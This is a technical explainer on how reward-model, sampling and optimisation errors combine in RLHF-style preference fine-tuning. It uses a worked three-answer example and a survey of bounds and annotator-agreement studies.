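# Reward-model, sampling and optimisation error in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

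## What objective does preference-based fine-tuning approximate?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This teaches it a lot about language and facts, but not to answer questions reliably. For example, it may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Preference-based fine-tuning then makes answers like the ones people preferred more probable.

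The best-known form of preference-based fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models and then for ChatGPT. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters preferred answers from a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (in print since July 2026) describes preference training as one part of a longer process that now also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

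Preference training aims to produce a model whose answers serve people well. Nobody has a formula for that, so each method optimises something computable instead. Measuring the error this substitution introduces first requires an exact statement of the target.

### The three stages

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline in three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written. According to the RLHF Book, the early InstructGPT-style recipe needed roughly 10,000 such answers. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. A policy, denoted π(y|x), is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

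Imitation is limited because good written answers are expensive and many qualities, such as tone or tact, have no single correct example. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so in the second stage, reward modelling, annotators compare answers that models have produced. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, but the label doesn't record why. The reason could be the correct name, the caution or the length. A second network, the reward model, is trained on many such labels to give any answer a numerical score. It is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced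 by one that produces a single number.

In the third stage, policy optimisation, the model writes answers to a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

### From comparisons to a reward

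Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r*(x,y), which nobody observes, and that the probability of an annotator preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference:

P(a beats b) = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

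When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Labels are therefore noisy even when the model is exactly right. The noise is useful because we can infer the size of the gap from how often the lower-reward response wins.

Fitting the learned reward r̂ is then a matter of maximum likelihood. For each labelled pair, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser, training minimises the logistic loss

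−log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)).

The loss is 0.69 when the learned reward is equal for the two responses. It falls to 0.31 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and rises to 1.31 when it is lower by 1.

This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a given prompt changes no predicted preference, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also leaves the best policy unchanged. A reward model that scores every answer to a prompt 5 points too high therefore does no harm, and only errors that differ between answers affect the best policy. Doubling all the rewards, however, changes both the predicted preferences and the best policy.

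### The objective and its optimum

The obvious next step would be to look for the policy with the highest expected reward. In practice the third stage adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The measure of movement is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and its unit is the nat. The KL-regularised objective is expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts. With the true reward it is

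J*(π) = E_x[ Σ_y π(y|x) r*(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref) ],

and Ĵ is the same expression with r̂ in place of r*. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point.

Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) add in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small divergence largely preserves the abilities the model already had.

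The worry about accuracy applies only to a learned reward. Someone who had r* would not have this worry and might reasonably choose a smaller β. J* is therefore partly a convention. It keeps the penalty at the same β so that J* and Ĵ differ only in the reward. Researchers can compute J* only in constructed experiments. In one such experiment, on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could plot the true reward each method achieved against its KL divergence.

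The objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt and write the two terms as one sum:

J*(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r*(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

= −β Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r*(x,y)/β)) ].

The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r*(x,y)/β) be what it does sum to, and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r*(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

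Putting π* into the sum leaves a KL divergence and a term that does not depend on the policy:

J*(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, its value is β log Z(x), and any other policy falls short by β KL(π‖π*). Each response's probability under π* is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore also has zero probability under π*, however good it is.

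The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a real network can't represent every distribution exactly. It also doesn't provide a way to sample from π*, so the third stage needs an optimiser. Computing Z(x) is infeasible because it is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

### A prompt with three answers

All of this can be computed in a small example. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the reference policy and true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. Let β = 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer B to A 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time.

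Here Z = 0.5 + 0.4e + 0.1/e ≈ 1.624, and the optimal value is log Z ≈ 0.485.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected true reward | KL from reference | Value J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Optimum | 0.308 | 0.669 | 0.023 | 0.647 | 0.162 | 0.485 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.084 |

The most that preference training can gain on this prompt, at this β, is 0.185. The policy in the last row, which always gives the best answer, B, has the highest expected reward of the three but the lowest value, below even the untrained model, because the penalty subtracts 0.916 for never giving the other answers. With β = 0.1 the penalty would be 0.092, and always answering B would be close to optimal. A policy can therefore be called suboptimal only for a given β.

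### Two other routes to the same optimum

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. It starts by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

r*(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that Bradley-Terry uses. DPO therefore replaces r̂ in the logistic loss with β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In the three-answer example, this implicit reward at the optimum is −0.485 for A, 0.515 for B and −1.485 for C, which are the true rewards minus log Z. With unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley-Terry and a sufficiently flexible policy, DPO would reach π*.

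Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward, without training the policy. Beirami and colleagues treat it as another attempt at optimising the KL-regularised objective, with N controlling the trade-off instead of β. A larger N gives more reward and more distance from the reference. They also show that, when no two responses tie, best-of-N returns a given response with probability F^N − G^N, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that response and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. If the scores are correct, best-of-2 in the example gives A, B and C probabilities 0.35, 0.64 and 0.01. Its value is 0.477, close to the optimum. Best-of-4 moves too far from the reference, and its value falls to 0.369. The KL divergence of best-of-2 is 0.153, whereas the commonly used formula, log N − (N−1)/N, gives 0.193.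 Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound.

In general, best-of-N matches π* only approximately. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that the two are not guaranteed to be close for a fixed N, and proposes a randomised version with a second setting that can be tuned along with N. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead draws N at random from a Poisson distribution, which comes close to the optimum when rewards are uniformly distributed. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that expected true reward may mean little in many practical settings. They use the win rate instead, which is how often one policy's answer beats another's, and by that measure a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal under mild conditions. The two standards can rank methods differently, and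 J* is the one for which the shortfall has the exact form above.

### Where error enters

Real training reaches its policy through a chain of substitutes for J*, and each substitution lets in an error of its own.

Preference labels are a proxy for what people want. They come from particular annotators judging particular answers, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes they are noisy measurements of one underlying reward. If annotators disagree for good reasons, or favour confident prose over correct prose, no number of labels will recover the right r*. This error is called misspecification, and it remains even with unlimited data because the assumed model cannot represent the truth.

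The learned reward r̂ approximates r*, the true reward behind the labels. Because r̂ is fitted to M comparisons, it differs from r* partly by chance. If the true gap between A and B is 1 but B wins six comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting gap is 0.41. The difference between r̂ and r* is the reward-model error. Its root mean square over responses from the reference policy is ε, calculated after subtracting any constant offset, which is harmless.

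Ĵ is still an average over all prompts and all responses, so training uses a sampled objective that estimates it from n prompts with m responses to each. Sampling error is the difference between an average and its estimate from finitely many draws. In the example, ten draws from the reference policy contain no C about 35% of the time, and such a batch gives no direct evidence about C's score.

Finally, the trained policy approximates the best policy on that objective. Optimisation error is the gap, on the objective the optimiser was given, between the policy it returns after T steps and the best policy in its class. If the reward is exactly right and a run moves 0.1 of probability from A to B before stopping, its value is 0.378, which is 0.107 below the optimum. Stopping early can also help. If the learned reward ranked B and C in the wrong order, a run that barely changed the policy would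 do better on J* than one that converged.

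## How does the total shortfall divide into separate errors?

Let π̂ be the policy that training returns. Its total shortfall is J*(π*) − J*(π̂), the value lost by using π̂ instead of π*, the best policy for the true reward. We can split the shortfall algebraically into parts with different causes.

### The error identity

Adding and subtracting the learned objective at both policies gives

J*(π*) − J*(π̂) = [J*(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J*(π̂)].

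This holds for any learned reward and any returned policy, however training went.

The outer brackets hold the reward-model error. Each compares J* with Ĵ at a single policy, so the KL penalty is the same on both sides and cancels. That leaves the average difference between learned and true reward on that policy's answers:

Ĵ(π) − J*(π) = E_x[ Σ_y π(y|x) (r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y)) ].

This average is how much the reward model overrates the policy. The outer brackets add up to the overrating of π̂ minus the overrating of π*. A constant offset is harmless because it overrates both policies equally and cancels. The reward model increases the shortfall when it overrates π̂'s answers more than those of π*.

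Liu and colleagues argue that the reward-model error that matters is the one at the response the optimiser selects. That response may be rare or absent in the preference data, so the model's average accuracy on that data is a poor guide to how much its errors add to the shortfall.

The middle bracket holds the optimisation error, less a correction. Let π̃ be the policy that exactly maximises Ĵ. The optimisation error is Ĵ(π̃) − Ĵ(π̂), which is never negative. The formula for the shortfall of an arbitrary policy, applied to the learned reward, shows that π* falls short of π̃ on Ĵ by β KL(π*‖π̃), averaged over prompts. So

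Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) = [Ĵ(π̃) − Ĵ(π̂)] − β KL(π*‖π̃).

The middle bracket is therefore at most the optimisation error. If the run converges, the bracket is zero or negative, because π̂ then does at least as well as π* on the learned objective.

### A reward model that overrates one answer

In the three-answer example, A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and true rewards 0, 1 and −1, with β = 1. If the reward model learns the rewards 0, 1 and 2, it scores A and B correctly but gives C, the worst answer, the highest reward. Such errors are most likely for rare answers. Only 19% of pairs drawn from the reference policy include C, and annotators prefer C to A 27% of the time even though A is better, so a few chance wins for C can distort the learned rewards.

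The policy that maximises the learned objective assigns probabilities of about 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318 to A, B and C. It scores 0.844 on the learned objective but −0.109 on the true one. The untrained reference policy scores 0.300 on the true objective, so training to convergence has made the model worse.

Suppose the run stops early, at a policy that multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/2) instead of exp(r̂), where r̂ is the learned reward, and then rescales. The resulting probabilities are 0.349, 0.461 and 0.190. This policy would be the exact optimum if β were 2. It loses 0.065 on the learned objective, but its true value is 0.209.

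| | Full optimisation | Half tilt |
|---|---|---|
| J*(π*) − Ĵ(π*) | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) | −0.291 | −0.226 |
| Ĵ(π̂) − J*(π̂) | 0.953 | 0.570 |
| Total shortfall | 0.594 | 0.276 |
| Optimisation error | 0 | 0.065 |
| True value J*(π̂) | −0.109 | 0.209 |

An optimisation error of 0.065 thus raises the true value by 0.318. It offsets the reward-model error because the optimiser moved less probability to C, the only answer the reward model overrates.

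This is a weak argument for stopping early in general. The half-tilted policy is still worse than the reference. Smaller tilts do better, but the true value along this path peaks at 0.3003, so the best choice was to hardly train at all. With a correct reward model, stopping at the half tilt would have lost 0.041. Whether optimisation error helps or hurts depends on the reward error, which the developer can't see.

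### Small reward errors do much less damage

The bracketed terms can be much larger than the shortfall they sum to. This is easiest to see when the optimiser converges, so that π̂ = π̃ and the shortfall is β KL(π̃‖π*).

Write e = r̂ − r* for the reward error, and consider the family of rewards r* + s·e, which runs from the true reward at s = 0 to the learned one at s = 1. For a single prompt, let A(s) be the logarithm of the normalising sum Z for that reward. Its first derivative is the mean of e/β under the policy that is optimal for that reward, and its second derivative is the variance of e/β under the same policy. Writing out the KL divergence gives

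KL(π̃‖π*) = A(0) − A(1) + A′(1).

By Taylor's theorem, the right-hand side equals A″(s)/2 for some s between 0 and 1. Multiplying by β gives

J*(π*) − J*(π̃) = Var_s(e) / (2β),

where the variance is over answers from an intermediate policy, part of the way from π* to π̃.

The shortfall therefore depends on the square of the error, whereas each outer bracket depends on the error itself. If the learned reward for C were −0.7 instead of 2, the error on C would be 0.3 instead of 3, and the shortfall after full optimisation would drop from 0.594 to 0.0012, a factor of almost 500. Squaring accounts for a factor of 100, and the remaining factor of about 5 comes from the policy giving C much less often.

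*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) uses a bound of this kind, in which the shortfall is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error under an intermediate policy. The error is measured after subtracting any offset that depends only on the prompt. The proof requires enough data to reduce the error to about β on every response the reference policy can produce. In the example, the error of 0.3 is small enough, but the error of 3 is far too large.

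The intermediate policy is awkward because nobody samples from it. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid it by deliberately overestimating the reward where data are scarce. They can then bound the shortfall by the squared error on the trained policy's own answers. Their method keeps collecting feedback on those answers, which corrects the overestimates. A reward model fitted once to a fixed set of labels gets no such correction, and in the example, overrating C causes the harm.

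Both results assume exact optimisation. An optimiser that stops early returns some other policy, and the three-bracket identity still applies to it.

### Where sampling enters

So far the optimiser has had access to Ĵ itself. In practice it works with the sampled objective, written Ĵ_S here, and the middle bracket splits again:

Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) = [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ_S(π*)] + [Ĵ_S(π*) − Ĵ_S(π̂)] + [Ĵ_S(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)].

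Sampling error affects the estimates for both policies. π* does not depend on the sample, so Ĵ_S(π*) is an ordinary, unbiased average. But the optimiser chose π̂ because it did well on this sample, so Ĵ_S(π̂) tends to be too high. Optimisation error now means the gap between π* and π̂ on the sampled objective.

The standard way to handle the choice of π̂ is to bound the largest sampling error of any policy in the class. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give the general form for supervised learning, in which the excess error is at most the approximation error, plus twice the largest sampling deviation, plus the optimisation error. Approximation error is the loss from using a class of networks that doesn't contain the ideal one. The sampling deviation is doubled because sampling enters in two places.

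Preference-based fine-tuning needs one more term, because its objective contains a learned reward:

total shortfall ≤ approximation error + reward-model error + 2 × largest sampling error + optimisation error.

Here the reward-model error is how much the reward model overrates π̂ minus how much it overrates the best policy in the class. Unlike the identity, the inequality replaces the signed sampling errors with their largest possible size, so it can't show one error offsetting another.

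In supervised learning the sample is fixed before training begins, whereas in RLHF only the prompts are fixed and the policy generates new responses as it changes.

In the example, eight responses drawn from the reference policy contain no C with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Suppose an optimiser with such a sample finds the best balance between A and B and leaves C at 0.1. It returns probabilities of 0.283 for A, 0.617 for B and 0.100 for C, with a true value of 0.411. This is higher than the true value of either the reference policy or the policy that used the whole learned reward, because the sample left out the one answer the reward model had wrong. The shortfall is 0.074 whatever score the reward model gave C. With a correct reward model, the same gap in the sample would only have lowered the true value.

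The split into approximation, estimation and optimisation error comes from Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. They reasoned that a sampled objective is only an approximation, so minimising it very precisely wastes computing time that could go to processing more examples. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent was among the worst optimisers but still gave some of the best learning results for a given amount of computation. When the reward is wrong, there is a different reason to optimise less precisely, because extra precision can do harm, as it does in the example, even with unlimited computing time.

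Bottou and Bousquet also distinguish problems limited by data from problems limited by computing time. Both limits apply to preference-based fine-tuning, since the number of human labels limits the reward model's accuracy and computing time limits the number of sampled responses and optimiser steps.

### The gap between measured and true objective

Two papers from early 2026 apply decompositions of this kind to RLHF. Both use the term "generalisation error", but for different quantities.

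*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the difference, for a given policy, between the objective measured in training and the true objective J*. The measured objective uses the learned reward, n prompts, m responses to each prompt and a clipped KL penalty. Training software estimates the KL divergence from the log-ratio log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] of each sampled response, and it often clips this log-ratio to the range [−τ, τ] so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the average.

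For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most the sum of three terms, with probability at least 1 − δ:

| Term | Bound |
|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) [ √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nm)) ] |
| Reward shift | C ε |
| KL clipping | β × the average amount by which the log-ratio's size exceeds τ |

The reward-shift term is the product of ε and the coverage coefficient C. In this bound, ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data it learned from, including any constant offset. C grows as the policy moves away from those data, and it also reflects any difference between the prompts used for labelling and those used for training.

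With 10,000 prompts, 4 responses per prompt, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the factor 1 + 2βτ is 2 and the square roots are 0.0148 and 0.0074, so the sampling term is about 0.044. If ε = 0.1 and C = 5, the reward term is 0.5. If 1% of the policy's responses have a log-ratio of 30 and the rest have log-ratios of at most 10, clipping adds 0.01.

With these values, the reward term is more than ten times the sampling term. Halving ε would lower the total from about 0.55 to about 0.30. Using four times as many prompts would halve the sampling term but lower the total only to about 0.53. Adding more responses per prompt would help even less, because the sampling term would still be 0.030 with unlimited responses.

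These figures are upper limits, so reward-model error may not be the larger error in a real run. The values of ε and C are also illustrative. Tang and colleagues note that ε can't be determined from ordinary preference labels, because it depends on the true reward, which is unobserved. The reward term assumes the worst case, in which the reward model's mistakes are largest on the answers whose probability training has raised the most. In the three-answer example after full optimisation, C is 1.28 and the root-mean-square error with offset is 0.949, which gives a bound of 1.22, compared with a true difference of 0.953. The bound is fairly tight there because the only mistake is on the answer whose probability rose the most. If the mistakes were scattered at random, they would largely cancel and the bound would be far too high.

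The three terms apply to a policy chosen before the sample was drawn. Tang and colleagues also give a version for policies chosen using the sample, in which only the sampling term is larger. For example, choosing the best of 100 saved versions of a model on the same 10,000 prompts raises that term from 0.044 to 0.066.

### The distance from the best policy

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound the total shortfall, but they assume that training uses the true reward. They also assume that this reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of the prompt and response, and that the policy class contains π*. The objective on n sampled prompts, J_S, uses the exact average over responses and the exact KL divergence, so prompts are the only source of sampling error.

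Their bound has three parts:

| Part | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Concentration error | The best value on the sampled prompts with the best value on all prompts |
| Optimisation error | The best value on the sampled prompts with the value training reached on them |
| Generalisation error | The trained policy's value on the sampled prompts with its value on all prompts |

This is the three-bracket identity with J_S in place of Ĵ and absolute values around each bracket.

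Using the true reward makes the sampling problem much easier. For each prompt, π* is the best possible response distribution, so no other policy can score higher on any sample of prompts. The sample can still fail to determine what to do on prompts unlike those it contains. Li and colleagues prove that, when prompts are varied enough and n is large enough, the true reward weights are very likely to be the only solution in the region they consider. When prompts are less varied, they assume that the sample still covers nearly all the relevant features. The shortfall of the policy that scores best on the sample then falls roughly as 1/√n, and early stopping adds a term that shrinks as the number of steps grows.

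Their simulations, with 24 and 32 features, agree with the predicted rates but don't test whether the assumptions fit a language model. The authors warn that relying on these guarantees in safety-critical uses, without allowing for a wrong reward model, could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

### Why the two bounds answer different questions

Tang and colleagues describe their analysis as the more general of the two, and this is true of their objective, which allows a learned reward and a clipped penalty. But their bound concerns how far a developer can trust the value reported for a training run, and does not establish that the value is good.

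The gap that Tang and colleagues bound, between the measured and true objectives, can differ from the total shortfall. In the example, a policy that always answers A has a total shortfall of 1.178. The reward model is exactly right about A, so with unlimited samples and no clipping, both objectives are −0.693 and the gap is zero. A reward model that scores every answer 0.2 too high creates a gap of 0.2 for every policy, but optimising it fully still gives π*, which has no shortfall.

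The bound from Li and colleagues compares the policy with π*, so it would reflect the failure of the policy that always answers A. It would not include the harm from overrating C, because their analysis starts from the true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. Fully optimising those rewards leaves no shortfall, whereas fully optimising the learned rewards leaves one of 0.594.

Tang and colleagues' terms, in the version that allows for a policy chosen using the sample, bound the difference between the measured and true objectives at π̂. The same terms, with the coverage coefficient of π*, bound that difference at π*. By the identity, the total shortfall is at most the sum of these two bounds and the optimisation error on the measured objective. The reward-model error therefore counts at both policies. If C were 5 for π̂ and 2 for π*, an ε of 0.1 would contribute up to 0.7. The combined bound covers every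 source of error but is too loose to predict the result of a particular run.

### Which resources reduce which error

The decompositions are most useful for working out what more data or computation would achieve. Bottou and Bousquet made a similar table for supervised learning, in which a larger class of functions lowers approximation error and raises estimation error. The table below extends theirs to preference-based fine-tuning. Each column changes one resource and holds everything else fixed, including β, τ and the way people give labels. "Larger model" means a larger reward model and a larger policy.

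| Error | More labels | More prompts | More responses per prompt | More steps | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that misrepresent what people want | Never shrinks | Never shrinks | Never shrinks | Never shrinks | Never shrinks |
| Reward-model error from too few labels | Shrinks | No change | No change | Can grow as the policy moves | Can shrink or grow |
| Networks unable to represent the best reward or policy | No change | No change | No change | No change | Shrinks |
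| Sampling error | No change | Shrinks | Shrinks to a floor set by the number of prompts | Can shrink or grow | Can grow |
| KL clipping | No change | No change | No change | Can grow as the policy moves | Can shrink or grow |
| Optimisation error | No change | Can shrink, through less noisy steps | Can shrink, through less noisy steps | Shrinks if training is stable | Can shrink or grow |

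## How much error do finite and noisy preference labels leave in the reward model?

We cannot observe the reward-model error ε directly, but we can use statistics to predict its size and whether more labels would reduce it. A small dataset gives imprecise rewards even if annotators behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Annotators also make mistakes, some of them systematic. Misspecification adds error that more labels cannot remove.

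### The precision of one reward gap

Suppose M annotators compare the same two responses, a and b, and a wins each comparison with probability p. The share of wins they record, p̂, has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/M). Inverting the logistic function turns that share into an estimated reward gap:

ĝ = log[p̂/(1 − p̂)].

The slope of this curve is 1/(p(1−p)), so a small error in p̂ becomes an error in ĝ that is larger by that factor. The standard error of the gap is therefore

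√(p(1−p)/M) / (p(1−p)) = 1/√(M p(1−p)).

| Win probability p | True gap | Standard error with 100 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 400 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 417 |
| 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 947 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.0 | 10,101 |

When one response is preferred almost every time, the labels carry little information about the size of the reward gap. If it is preferred with probability p = 0.99, 100 labels contain one reversal on average. There is a 37% chance that they contain none, in which case the best-fitting gap is infinite. The labels still reliably show which response is preferred. The majority of 100 labels is wrong about 2% of the time at p = 0.6, and practically never at p = 0.99.

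The shortfall caused by an error in the gap depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a and b equal probability and β = 1, the optimal policy π* gives a with probability p. The variance of the reward error under π* is then p(1−p) times the squared error in the gap, and this factor cancels the p(1−p) in the squared standard error. The expected shortfall is therefore about 1/(2M) for any p, or 0.005 with 100 labels. But if p = 0.99 and the reference policy gives b 99 times as often as a, π* gives each response half the time, and overestimating the gap by 1 causes a shortfall of about 0.11. The exact size of a large gap matters most when the reference policy rarely gives the better response.

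### From one pair to many prompts

Few preference datasets have a hundred labels for the same pair, so the reward model must generalise from one pair to others. The simplest reward model is linear in d features taken from the language model. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting its weights is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. They list d as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

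The single-pair calculation extends to this case. When M is large, each of the d weights adds 1/M to the mean squared error in the reward gap over the labelled pairs, with each pair's squared error multiplied by p(1−p). The total is d/M, so the typical error on this scale is √(d/M). For near-even comparisons, p(1−p) is about 1/4, so the typical error in the gap itself is about 2√(d/M). With 4,096 features and 100,000 labels, this is about 0.40, as large as the true gap in a 60:40 comparison. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.6 million labels.

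Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, gave an early guarantee of this kind for RLHF with finite data. When the labels cover every feature direction, the root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² M) ).

Here γ is the value of p(1−p) for a gap as large as the largest reward the model allows. If that reward is 2, 1/γ is 9.5, and if it is 5, 1/γ is about 150. The bound is loose for most datasets because it treats every comparison as if it had this largest gap. Zhu and colleagues also note that the features of meaningful text probably occupy far fewer than d dimensions, which would make the real error smaller than the calculation with 4,096 features suggests.

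The guarantee covers only the ways in which the labelled pairs differ. Suppose nearly every pair differs in length, but only one in 1,000 differs in whether an answer invents a citation. With 100,000 near-even comparisons, the standard error is about 0.006 for the weight on length and 0.2 for the weight on invented citations. If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight can't be estimated. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which always choosing the one with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in reward on average, for any number of labels. Pessimism, which lowers the rewards of poorly covered responses, avoids this failure.

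No method of fitting the same data removes the dependence on d and coverage in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves one for every method that learns from a fixed dataset, including DPO. A construction in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) shows why d matters. Two candidate rewards differ on only one prompt, which appears with probability 1/d, so only about M/d of the labels help distinguish them.

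InstructGPT's annotators ranked several answers at once. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, but these give less information than six independent labels. The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove for this procedure improves with the number of rankings.

### Reward models that learn their own features

Real reward models adjust their features during training. When Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to such models, it gained a term that does not vanish with unlimited labels. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term and recovers the √(d/M) rate, where d is now the number of trainable parameters. The proof requires the labelled pairs to carry information about every parameter. M labels can give information about at most M independent combinations of parameters, so 100,000 labels can't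 meet this condition for a network with billions of parameters.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the reward model's error using the number of candidate reward functions instead of the number of parameters. If the true reward is one of N candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the summed squared error over the labelled pairs is at most a constant times log(N/δ). The bound therefore grows slowly as the number of candidates increases.

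*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the true reward varies smoothly with its input. This assumption is more realistic, but under it the error bounds shrink much more slowly as labels are added. With ten input dimensions and a smoothness of 2 (roughly, two bounded derivatives), the bound on the fitting error falls as M^(−1/7), where M is the number of labels, so halving it takes 128 times as many labels. The bound on the true reward lost by always choosing the option with the highest learned reward falls as the cube root of this, M^(−1/21), so halving it takes about two million times as many labels.

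The rate improves when preferences are clear, meaning that on most prompts the best response wins well over half its comparisons. In the limit of very clear preferences, halving the shortfall again takes only 128 times as many labels. This is compatible with the large standard errors for lopsided comparisons, because Luo and colleagues study a policy that always picks the top response. That policy depends only on the order of the rewards, while the KL-regularised optimum also depends on their sizes.

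### How often people agree

People sometimes contradict their own earlier preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same answer 68% of the time. This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, with a standard error of at least five percentage points. As a rough guide, if each choice matched a person's settled preference with probability 0.8, two choices would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and one label in five would be wrong by that person's own standard.

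Different people agree less often. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowd workers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. On the 2,885 comparisons where both the experts and the crowd workers agreed among themselves, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The groups' majority labels differed about as often when the answers came from models of very different quality, so similarity in model quality doesn't explain the disagreement between the groups.

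Many teams use AI judges to avoid the cost of human labels, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*. Several recent papers compare such judges with people on different tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), they compared dementia-care dialogues. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) concerns grammar corrections. The task in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) was to decide whether a response broke a stated rule, which is a more concrete judgement than a preference. Some results use κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

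| Source | Agreement among people | AI judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% with their own earlier choice | 60% |
| Jha | 50% between two experts | 43–47% with experts, 47–54% with crowd workers |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% between two people | 72% with the majority |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | κ = 0.52 | 81% with the majority |
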